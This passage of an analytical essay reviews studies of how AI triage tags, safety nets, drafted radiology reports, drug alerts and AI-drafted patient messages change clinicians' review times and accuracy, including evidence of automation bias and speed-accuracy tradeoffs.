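Most organized screening programs in Europe have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. A mammogram is usually four X-rays, two of each breast. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, a consensus conference usually decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Many other scans go to a single radiologist, who works through a queue and writes a report on each.

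Software can take over part of this work in several ways:

- sort the queue so that urgent scans come first;
- mark suspicious regions on the images;
- label a scan as normal before a radiologist opens it;
- replace one of the two radiologists;
- draft the report for a radiologist to correct and sign.

When AI replaces one of two radiologists, it saves a whole reading, but the remaining radiologist can take as long as before. If AI marks areas on the image, the reading can take longer because the radiologist has to check the marks. AI labels and draft reports can make the reading shorter, but this may mean the radiologist is no longer looking properly.

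Using AI to sort the queue of scans mostly affects how long patients wait. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system that introduced a tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. If the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, although the number of scans rose by 16 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that reading time was stable, but the figure includes the wait for the scanner and the time in the queue, so even cutting reading time from ten minutes to five would barely change it.

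The same radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the tool detected in the first year and 12 percent in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or may have stopped checking it so carefully.

### Ordinary reading times

A normal reading of a mammogram is already very short. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report a median of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds across 438,484 readings in Norway's national program in 2024. Timing started when the radiologist opened the woman's record and stopped when they entered a score from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion).

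The longest recorded reading time was 4 hours and 47 minutes. The researchers excluded readings over ten minutes as probable interruptions. This removed only 0.6 percent of the readings but lowered the mean from 48 to 41 seconds.

An older European guideline recommended reading 60 mammograms an hour. British readers in a large trial worked at about that rate, averaging 0.98 minutes per mammogram, according to Health Imaging's *DBT exams take twice as long to read as 2D mammograms*. They averaged 2.09 minutes when the scan included tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. Reading can be much slower in laboratory studies. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites one in which radiologists took about two and a half minutes per mammogram, with or without AI.

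A reading of 25 seconds, or about six seconds per image, is not evidence of neglect. We can't use the minimum reading time from earlier to judge whether it is too short, because a mammogram contains hardly any text. Most of these scans also show no cancer. In Norway, screening detected cancer in 0.63 percent of the women who attended.

Chest X-rays take longer, largely because the radiologist has to write a report. In Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, radiologists at a 12-hospital American system averaged 189 seconds per X-ray without AI, and about four in five of the X-rays were of the chest. Junior radiologists in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) took 147 seconds to draft a chest X-ray report. The three radiologists in *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* averaged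 72, 134 and 143 seconds.

One to three minutes is a reasonable baseline for a chest X-ray with a written report. These figures include both looking at the image and writing the report, so a radiologist who uses a draft could save half a minute of dictation and still look at the image for just as long.

### Sixteen seconds for a scan marked normal

The best field data on reading times with AI come from PRAIM, a study in which 119 radiologists at 12 German sites screened 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

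Vara's software sorts mammograms into three groups. It tags those that look clearly unsuspicious as "normal", and in PRAIM 57 percent of mammograms got this tag. Radiologists can see the tag in the worklist and open a tab that shows only the scans tagged normal, one after another, for "expedited reading".

The software applies a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5 percent of scans. The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious, the software shows a warning, points to a region of the image and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. All other scans get neither a tag nor a warning.

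| Software's assessment | Median reading time |
|---|---|
| Normal | 16 seconds |
| No tag or warning | 30 seconds |
| Safety net | 99 seconds |

The 99 seconds presumably include the second look. The mean times were higher than the medians, at 39 seconds for normal scans and 67 seconds for all others.

The nine-second difference between the 16 seconds and the Norwegian median of 25 doesn't show how much time the tag saved. The Norwegian figure covers easy and difficult scans together, while the software tags the easy ones, which radiologists would probably have read faster anyway. For technical reasons the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so they don't know how long radiologists would have spent on the same scans without the tag. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists spent 43 percent less time on normal scans, but this is compared with the other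 scans in the AI group.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists with the software detected cancer in 6.7 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group. Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

The adjustment matters a lot because the researchers did not assign scans to groups at random. The radiologists chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each scan. Some used it for all the scans tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to the kinds of scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The result held up in several tests, but a randomized trial would be more convincing.

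A scan also counted in the AI group if only one of its two radiologists used Vara's viewer. For 59 percent of the group, the other radiologist read the scan without AI, so PRAIM can't show what would happen if everyone read the normal scans quickly.

Most of the extra cancers seem to have come from the scans in the table that took longest to read. Radiologists saw the safety net's warning 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a total gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Some of the 204 cancers might never have harmed the woman, since 61 were early growths that had not spread beyond the milk ducts.

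### Fewer readings in the Swedish trial

The Swedish trial MASAI did assign women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software estimated cancer risk from each mammogram. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks on suspicious regions. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

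*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44.2 percent less screen reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group. Another review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, says that about 90 percent of the AI group's scans went to a single radiologist. With two readings for each of the rest, that makes 90 + (2 × 10) = 110 readings per 100 scans, 45 percent fewer than the control group's 200. Radiologists did not have to read faster to achieve this, and the saving in readings would be the same however long they spent on each scan.

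The trial also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20 percent or more, as it was designed to. Screening caught 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

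This is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can do as well as two without it on most scans. It is much weaker evidence about quick readings, partly because the total number of interval cancers doesn't show which scans they came from. Radiologists could have missed more cancers among the low-risk scans but caught more among the high-risk ones, where they had the software's marks and a colleague to help.

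In Norway, two radiologists read each screening mammogram. Hovda and colleagues estimated that replacing one of them with AI would cut screen reading from 9 to 4.5 percent of the work at the country's breast centers. They assumed that a reading takes one minute and that examining a recalled woman takes an hour. If AI led radiologists to recall 5.5 percent of women instead of 3.2 percent, the additional examinations would take more time than AI had saved on reading.

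### Reports that AI has drafted

When software drafts the report, the radiologist still reads every scan but starts from the draft. The measured time savings are mostly modest. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier, and the average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. In *From Bench to Bedside*, the average fell from 147 to 119 seconds. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, two of the three radiologists were faster with drafts and the third was slower, and the overall saving of nine seconds could have been due to chance.

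Huang and colleagues also had other radiologists rate 800 reports without knowing which ones had started as AI drafts, and the raters found no difference in clinical accuracy. The number of reports that later needed correction was 16 before AI drafts were introduced and 17 with them.

These checks could still miss a rise in rare but serious errors. If the drafts doubled such errors from 1 to 2 percent, there would be about four in the 400 reviewed reports written without drafts and eight in the 400 written with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later corrections include only the errors that someone noticed.

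The radiologists' edits are better evidence that they read the drafts. For the median chest X-ray, the number of words they added, deleted or replaced came to 31 percent of the draft's length. For other X-rays it was 63 percent. Some of these edits were probably stylistic, but a radiologist who was only clicking to approve wouldn't have made them.

The junior radiologists in *From Bench to Bedside* also wrote slightly better reports with AI. The journal version, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, gives average quality scores of 4.36 with AI drafts and 4.12 without. The comparison is fairly good because one junior from each group reported on every patient. But a senior radiologist then revised and signed each report, so the times cover preparing a report, not signing off on it.

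Two reader studies also measured accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that five radiologists saved 14 seconds on each of 758 chest X-rays and detected certain findings more often. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) also reports better accuracy when AI had filled in the report form. Its participants saw the same X-rays in three sessions, and the AI session always came last, so they may have remembered some of the images. But accuracy didn't improve in the second session, which makes memory a less likely explanation.

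The largest time saving has the weakest evidence. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that interpreting a CT scan and writing it up took 26 minutes without AI and 13 with it. These times were self-reported, and the researchers say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation. Until that is done, the 13 minutes saved could come from typing less or from spending less time examining the scan.

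### Sensible allocation or misplaced trust

There is a good argument for reading scans tagged normal quickly and spending any spare time on the others. In PRAIM's AI group, reading each of the 154,891 scans tagged normal once, at the mean of 39 seconds, would take about 1,680 hours. Radiologists found 20 cancers among them, or one per 84 hours. Reading the other 105,848 scans once, at 67 seconds each, would take about 1,970 hours, and they contained 1,659 of the detected cancers, or one per 1.2 hours.

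Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI marked as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, and radiologists would have recalled fewer women.

The software sometimes tags a cancer as normal, and a radiologist who trusts the tag may then miss it. Radiologists nearly always agree with the tag, but this doesn't show how often they miss such cancers. Across both groups, they found cancer in only 45 of the 262,055 scans that the software had called normal, so someone who approved every tag without opening the scan would appear to be right 99.98 percent of the time.

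A more useful comparison is how radiologists with and without Vara's viewer handled the scans that the software called normal:

| Scans the software called normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group raised concerns about normal scans as often as their colleagues did, which they wouldn't have done if they were approving every scan. But they found fewer cancers. At the control group's rate they would have found 36, so the tag may have delayed diagnosis for 16 women.

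The gap has other possible explanations. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6 percent of the time. The counts are also not adjusted for radiologists' choice of software. Vara's viewer lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious scans, so a radiologist who noticed something odd in a scan tagged normal may have switched to the usual software. The cancer could then have counted for the control group. Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net led to 204 diagnoses in the same group of women.

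What would separate sensible allocation from misplaced trust is the share of the software's misses that radiologists caught:

> catch rate = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers that appeared later)

The calculation should include only scans that the software called normal. PRAIM reports the number of cancers found at screening for both groups, but its results were published before the two to three years of follow-up that would show how many cancers were found later.

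Suppose the follow-up finds 16 later cancers among the normal scans in the AI group and 20 in the control group. Radiologists would then have caught 20 of 36 cancers in the AI group and 25 of 45 in the control group, or 56 percent in both. The AI group would have had fewer cancers to find, and the quick readings would have done no harm. If the follow-up instead finds 40 in the AI group and 20 in the control group, the catch rates would be 33 and 56 percent, a serious sign of misplaced trust. A trial that hid the tag on a random half of the normal scans would give a clearer answer, because radiologists couldn't choose which scans to read with it.

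A small experiment suggests that people reading mammograms are more likely to miss a cancer when AI has missed it first. Ten readers from the British screening program read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes, first without AI and six weeks later with it. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the software had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71 percent of these cancers (about ten) alone and 39 percent (five or six) with the software.

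This is a drop of 45 percent, the same as the gap between 2.3 and 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in PRAIM. The match is probably a coincidence, because both figures are based on so few cancers. Two thirds of the mammograms in the experiment showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening, so the readers' habits may also have been different.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, draws on the experiment to advise trainees to form their own view before they open the software's output, and to "learn to notice when you are reading faster". The first piece of advice is sound, and PRAIM's safety net works that way. The second would probably not have helped the readers in this experiment. On the cancers that the software missed, they looked at 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without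 it, a difference of less than one glance over a 25-second reading. Each glance lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it.

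## How long clinicians spend on alerts, medication orders and AI-drafted text

Software issues a drug alert when it finds a possible problem with an order a doctor has just entered, whereas a "normal" tag on a mammogram means there is probably nothing to find. Doctors reject most drug alerts, often within seconds, so the usual worry is that they ignore the software. With AI-drafted messages and notes, the usual worry is that clinicians trust the software too much.

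### From the drug order to the pop-up

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes the alerts that Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, used in 2013 and 2014:

1. The doctor enters one or more drug orders and tries to sign them.
2. The software compares each order with the patient's recorded allergies and other drugs.
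3. If it finds a conflict, a window opens, and the doctor can't continue without responding.
4. The doctor clicks "Override" to keep the order or "Erase Order" to cancel it.

A single order could trigger up to 18 warnings, and serious ones looked the same as trivial ones. An interaction warning named only the categories of the two drugs. The doctor had to click "Details" to learn which drugs they were and how dangerous the combination was.

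About a quarter of the orders triggered a warning, and staff accepted 5.3 percent of the alerts. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, was therefore about 95 percent. Later studies found similar rates elsewhere. Doctors at a Belgian hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*). At a Saudi hospital in 2020, the override rate was 92.2 percent across 7,098 alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*).

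A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason doctors gave for an override was "Will Monitor as Recommended", at 33 percent, and another 27 percent of reasons were that they would adjust the dose as recommended. Software with only two buttons, like Bayview's, would record both as rejections. A doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason closes the window, but checking whether the doctor later ordered the blood test or changed the dose would show whether the reason was true.

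Experts who review overrides afterwards disagree about how many are mistakes. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reported in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* that doctors in American primary care overrode about 60 percent of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68 percent of a sample of these overrides appropriate, leaving nearly a third that were not. At the Belgian hospital, pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2 percent of the overrides they reviewed. The standards differ, since a pharmacist may consider an override unwise but not worth a phone call. By the Belgian standard, though, a doctor could have overridden these alerts without reading them and nearly always been right.

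### Alert dwell time

Alert dwell time is the time from when an alert appears to when the clinician dismisses it. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues introduced the measure in *Alert dwell time* (2015) and calculated it from old log files for 25,965 drug interaction alerts. The median was 8 seconds, and the longest was 4,913 seconds (82 minutes), presumably because the clinician had walked away. Schreiber, Gregoire and colleagues used a related measure in *Think time* (2017) to study how clinicians behaved after a reduction in interaction alerts.

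The largest set of timings comes from Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed more than 1.2 million alerts between June 2015 and November 2016. They left out drug interaction alerts, which the software couldn't time accurately, and any alert that stayed open for more than ten minutes.

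| | Hospital inpatients | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per alert | 2.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Closed in under 2 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Closed in under 3 seconds | 67% | 39% |
| Closed in under 4 seconds | 80% | 62% |
| Median for patient safety alerts | 5.2 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| Median if the clinician had to type or pick an answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Most Duke alerts were about paperwork or forgotten steps. One reminded doctors to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes. Another, about a missing weight, was 36 words long, which takes an average reader nine seconds. Doctors closed half of the inpatient alerts of this type within 2.1 seconds, enough time to read about eight words. But the alert states the problem in its first sentence, which is ten words long, so doctors need to read very little of the text.

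Review times for patient safety alerts are more worrying. One alert at Duke warned that the doctor had ordered ordinary blood for a patient who seemed to need irradiated blood. Its 30 words would take nearly eight seconds to read, but clinicians spent a median of just over five seconds on safety alerts. Another alert, which warned against giving contrast dye to patients with poor kidney function, had only 16 words, so clinicians could read it once in the median time. Elias and colleagues think that when clinicians closed alerts in under two seconds, they were probably often acting out of habit, with little conscious thought.

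One recommendation is to make clinicians take more than one step to close a critical alert. That would increase how long the alert stays open, but some of the extra time would be spent typing and choosing from a menu, not reviewing the alert.

### Why a fast dismissal can be correct

A doctor who has seen an alert many times recognizes it without reading it and needs only the one fact specific to the patient. Bayview's software, for example, warned about a duplicate whenever the patient had received the same drug in the last 24 hours, even if it was a drug commonly given several times a day. A doctor who meant to order the next dose could correctly dismiss this warning in a second.

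But the doctor has to know what the alert is about. When a rare allergy warning looks just like the daily warning about duplicates, a doctor who dismisses alerts by their appearance will dismiss both.

Dwell times fall with practice. At Duke, the median dwell time for a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure fell from 10 seconds in its first two months to 6 seconds from the third month on. The doctors may have learned where to look or which answer closes the alert. Elias and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no data linking dwell time to changes in care.

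The clinicians at Duke who saw the most alerts spent about as long on each one as clinicians did overall. The top 5 percent saw an average of 169 alerts a month, compared with 12 for the median clinician. They spent 788 seconds a month on them, or 4.7 seconds per alert, while the average for all clinicians was 4.8 seconds. These figures give no sign that a high number of alerts led clinicians to rush, although the two groups may have seen different alerts, and a few long times can distort a mean.

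In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues directly tested the effect of alert frequency on 127 university students. The students ordered 60 drugs in a hospital's training software, and an alert appeared on 10, 50 or 80 percent of the orders. All students then ordered another 20 drugs and got the same ten alerts. They thought they were testing how easy the software was to use, and the researchers told them to work as quickly as possible.

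| Alerts in the first part | Median dwell time in the second part | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen many alerts spent about a third less time on each one but responded correctly about as often. Baysari and colleagues also found no link between the time spent on an alert and whether the response was correct. This is decent evidence that speed alone doesn't make responses less accurate when, as here, the alerts are easy and all the necessary facts are on the screen. But a doctor on a ward may have to open the patient's record to find the last kidney test.

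The students made most of their mistakes on alerts that should have led them to cancel the order, and those alerts are the reason for having the system. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher for alerts that they should have overridden. With half the alerts of each type, students were right about 95 percent of the time when they should have overridden the alert and 81 percent when they should have cancelled the order. Overriding let them finish their list of drugs. Nobody told them when they were wrong, and hospital doctors rarely find out about their own mistakes either.

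Clinicians spend longer on alerts they can open when they choose than on pop-ups that interrupt them. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts of the first kind, sent to primary care physicians. For about a third of them, the physician opened the alert and then went straight to the patient's record. The others stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds. These alerts may have taken longer to read than Duke's pop-ups, so the difference doesn't prove that interruptions make clinicians rush. Opening the record is better evidence that the physician looked into the problem than a few extra seconds with the alert on screen.

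### What changed when Bayview removed alerts

In January 2014, Bayview switched off warnings about interactions of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. Over the next five months, the share of drug orders that triggered a warning fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent. Staff accepted 7.4 percent of the warnings, up from 5.3 percent.

Among orders with just one warning, staff accepted 2.1 percent of interaction alerts (398 of 19,217) before the intermediate alerts were removed and 3.9 percent (175 of 4,461) afterwards. Staff may have begun to take the remaining alerts more seriously, but the rate could also have risen without any change in their behavior. If they had always accepted severe alerts at the later rate, the earlier total could have consisted of 175 acceptances among 4,461 severe alerts and 223 (1.5 percent) among 14,756 intermediate ones. Removing the intermediate alerts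 would then raise the average by itself, much as automatic approval of easy insurance requests raises the denial rate for the rest.

The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier data. The alerts that the hospital hadn't changed are a better test of whether staff became more attentive. Among these, acceptance stayed at 7.7 percent for duplicate warnings and fell from 21.4 to 17.9 percent for allergy warnings.

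The change still spared staff about 22,600 interruptions in five months. At McDaniel's 8 seconds each, that saves the whole hospital about 50 hours. The time saved is a minor benefit, as it was at Duke, where the median clinician spent less than a minute a month on inpatient alerts. Elias and colleagues think clinicians tire of alerts because of the interruptions. But Bayview's staff also erased 223 fewer orders in response to single interaction alerts. Some of those orders may have been dangerous, but the researchers didn't measure harm to patients.

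### What a pharmacist has to check

In hospitals, a pharmacist usually verifies a drug order before a nurse gives the drug. The pharmacist has to consider several facts together, such as the dose and the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs. Pharmacists also see more medication alerts than anyone else, according to *When an Alert is Not an Alert* (Reese, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2018), an eye-tracking study of 10 pharmacists during 567 verifications.

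A thorough check can take minutes. *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts* tested an alert for patients with two or more opioid painkillers ordered "as needed" for the same purpose, which can leave the nurse unsure which one to give. A pharmacist reviewed the charts of 60 of these patients and estimated times for assessing the alert, solving the problem and documenting the result:

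| What the pharmacist did | Average time |
|---|---|
| Found that no action was needed | 5 minutes |
| Stopped one or more orders | 7 minutes |
| Made more complicated changes | 14 minutes |
| Contacted a doctor or nurse | 21 minutes |

A pharmacist who verifies 300 orders in an eight-hour shift has an average of at most 96 seconds for each. At most 32 percent of the orders could get a five-minute check, even if the pharmacist did nothing else. Most orders are presumably simpler than these opioid cases, and a pharmacist who has just checked a patient's other drugs doesn't need to start again with that patient's next order.

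The time worth spending on an alert depends on how often reviewing it leads to a change. The pharmacist changed something for 77 percent of the patients with opioid alerts, so five-minute checks would find a patient who needed a change every six or seven minutes. At the 3.2 percent that Van De Sijpe and colleagues found for overridden interaction alerts, the same checks would lead to one recommendation every two and a half hours. A hospital with few pharmacists should spend their time on alerts like the opioid ones, and could reasonably review the overridden interaction alerts much more briefly.

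A hospital that wants to know whether workload causes missed errors needs to compare the number missed per order on busy and quiet shifts. A pharmacist who misses two errors in 200 orders on a quiet shift and four in 400 on a busy one has the same rate on both, even though the count doubled. The hospital also needs to compare similar orders, because a busy shift may have more emergencies.

### Replies that AI has drafted

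Doctors increasingly sign text that AI has written. Many American clinics let patients message them through an online portal. Message volume rose by 157 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic and stayed high, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Software can now draft replies for doctors to edit and send.

At New York University, AI drafts of replies to patients cut response time by only 7 percent, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A reply must have taken about 4 minutes and 45 seconds without a draft and 4 minutes and 25 seconds with one. Sending the drafts unread would have saved nearly all of that time, so most clinicians probably did more than click "send".

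*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live use, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts lightened their work. The drafts were also generally longer than what clinicians wrote themselves, which helps explain why they save so little time.

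A doctor who writes 40 words a minute would take 90 seconds to write a 60-word reply. Reading a 150-word AI draft takes 38 seconds, so the doctor loses time if editing it takes more than 52 seconds. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing may take longer than writing. The researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and compared AI drafts with real replies. This comparison shows fairly directly how much a doctor would have to change, but only indirectly how long the changes would take.

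### Errors that physicians sent to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PCMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

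For each of these errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. Some physicians sent drafts containing errors without editing them.

This is a poor result, especially since the mistakes weren't rare. Four of the 18 drafts (22 percent) were wrong, so a physician who read carefully would have come across one every few minutes. The study was small, though, and the patients weren't the physicians' own. A physician who knows that her patient stopped taking a drug last month would notice if a draft advised him to continue it. But a physician with a full inbox has less time than one in a study.

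The misses don't prove that the physicians read too fast, because finding a mistake may take information from outside the material they were reviewing, as with a wrong balance at Pressler.

### Missing information in fluent drafts

Some of the worst mistakes in AI drafts are omissions. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examined AI replies to patients' messages to their primary care physicians. Among the 139 replies to general messages, the researchers found shortcomings in gathering information in 37 percent, such as failing to ask a suitable follow-up question, and shortcomings in the information given in 40 percent, such as a poor match with what the patient needed to know. The AI could see the patient's medications but not the notes from earlier visits.

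It is hard to notice when a well-written AI draft leaves out a question. If a patient writes that he feels dizzy, a paragraph about drinking more water looks complete. To see that it should have asked about his new blood pressure drug, the doctor has to work out what a good reply would contain. That is most of the thinking involved in writing a reply, so the draft saves little more than typing.

The same problem affects visit notes that software drafts from a recording of the appointment. An average reader needs about two minutes to read a 500-word note. In that time, a doctor who remembers the conversation can spot a drug the patient never mentioned. A symptom that the software left out is harder to catch, especially if the doctor signs in the evening after twenty other visits. If the log shows that the doctor signed without changing a word, the note may have been good or the doctor may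 not have read it. A few edits to the wording don't show that the doctor looked for omissions either.

Checking time therefore depends on how much the clinician has to know, which often has little to do with the length of the text. An alert usually concerns one fact, and a doctor who already knows it can respond in two seconds. A drug order depends on several facts, which may be in different parts of the record. To check a drafted reply, the clinician needs to know whatever a good answer would require, including facts missing from the draft.

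The minimum reading time for a draft should include the source material. Suppose a patient's message has 100 words, the draft reply 150, and the last visit note 500. Reading only the draft takes 38 seconds, but reading all three takes 189. A doctor who sends the reply after 40 seconds may have read the whole draft but could not also have read the visit note, though she may not need to if she remembers the visit well.

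## What happens to accuracy when review gets faster

To measure how review time affects accuracy, researchers give people different amounts of time for the same task and count their errors. The minimum time needed to read a file can show that a doctor didn't read it, but not how many more mistakes the doctor makes in one minute than in two.

### The speed–accuracy curve

In 1911 the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different lengths and asked which was longer. He sorted the answers by how long each had taken and found an orderly relation between time and accuracy. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes the same pattern in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants. The usual explanation is that we collect evidence until we have enough for one answer. Someone in a hurry settles for less evidence, so a misleading early impression is more likely to determine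 the answer.

*Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* summarizes the psychologist Wickelgren's description of how accuracy typically changes with decision time. For a short initial period, people do no better than chance. Their accuracy then rises steeply and levels off, after which more time no longer improves it.

Psychologists often measure accuracy as d′ ("d-prime"), which expresses how well someone tells two kinds of cases apart. It is 0 for a person who guesses. If half the cases are wrong and the person doesn't favor either answer, a d′ of 1 means about 69 percent correct and a d′ of 2 about 84 percent. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives the standard equation for the curve:

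> d′ = ceiling × (1 − e^(−rate × (time − delay))), or 0 if the time is shorter than the delay

In an invented example, two tasks both have a ceiling of 2.5. Comparing two codes has a delay of 1 second and a rate of 0.5 per second, while checking a patient's file has a delay of 20 seconds and a rate of 0.02 per second.

| Time per case | Correct when comparing codes | Correct when checking a file |
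|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 89% | 89% |
| 120 seconds | 89% | 86% |
| 60 seconds | 89% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | 89% | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 86% | 50% |

Cutting review time from four minutes to 20 seconds does not lower accuracy on the codes, but it reduces the file check to guesswork. The drop in accuracy also depends on the starting time. On the file check, accuracy falls 3 percentage points when review time drops from four minutes to two, and another 11 when it drops from two minutes to one.

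Extra time is useless if the evidence isn't there, as when Ralph Gulko compared his two screens.

People under a tight deadline may also guess on some cases and take their normal time on the rest. Heitz describes an experiment by Yellott in which answers to a simple color task fitted this pattern well, though the pattern can't explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy in general. Guessing on some cases can be the better strategy for a reviewer with very little time, although the reviewer would have to admit that most files went unread. In the example, a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every file is right half the time. Spending two minutes on one file in six and approving the others unread takes just as long on average and raises accuracy to 56 percent.

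### Radiologists at double speed

In a pilot study published in 2015, the radiologist Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and seven colleagues tested five radiologists on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They chose 53 scans from a teaching hospital, sorted them into four levels of difficulty and measured how long each radiologist normally took. Each radiologist then reported on 12 scans at that speed and on 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed.

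At normal speed, the radiologists had 6 major misses in 60 reports. At double speed they had 16, so the rate rose from 10 to 27 percent.

The 60 reports in each group came from only five radiologists, so they may not be independent. If they are, a true increase of 3 to 30 percentage points would fit these results. Four of the five radiologists did worse at the higher speed, but if speed made no difference, four or more would still do worse about 19 percent of the time. They also read different scans at the two speeds, so the fast set may have been a little harder. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of scans.

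AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* gives an average of about 25 minutes for reporting a CT scan. Halving that would save 12.5 minutes per scan but, if Sokolovskaya's rates are right, add one major miss for every six scans. The hospital would gain 75 minutes of a radiologist's time for each additional major miss.

Radiologists under pressure have more ways to cope at work than in an experiment. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* mentions setting a complex case aside to read when less tired. But the pressure at work also lasts longer than 12 scans. In an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds. Nearly all of them managed to read in half their original time, but they said they couldn't have kept it up.

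Whitaker and Cox cite that study in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*. Their own small experiment found no harm from speed. They randomly split 21 student radiographers into three groups and showed them 30 X-rays, half of which had a fracture or dislocation.

| Time per X-ray | Correct overall | Injuries found | Healthy X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
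| 15 seconds | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| 30 seconds | 78% | 83% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 75% | 76% | 73% |

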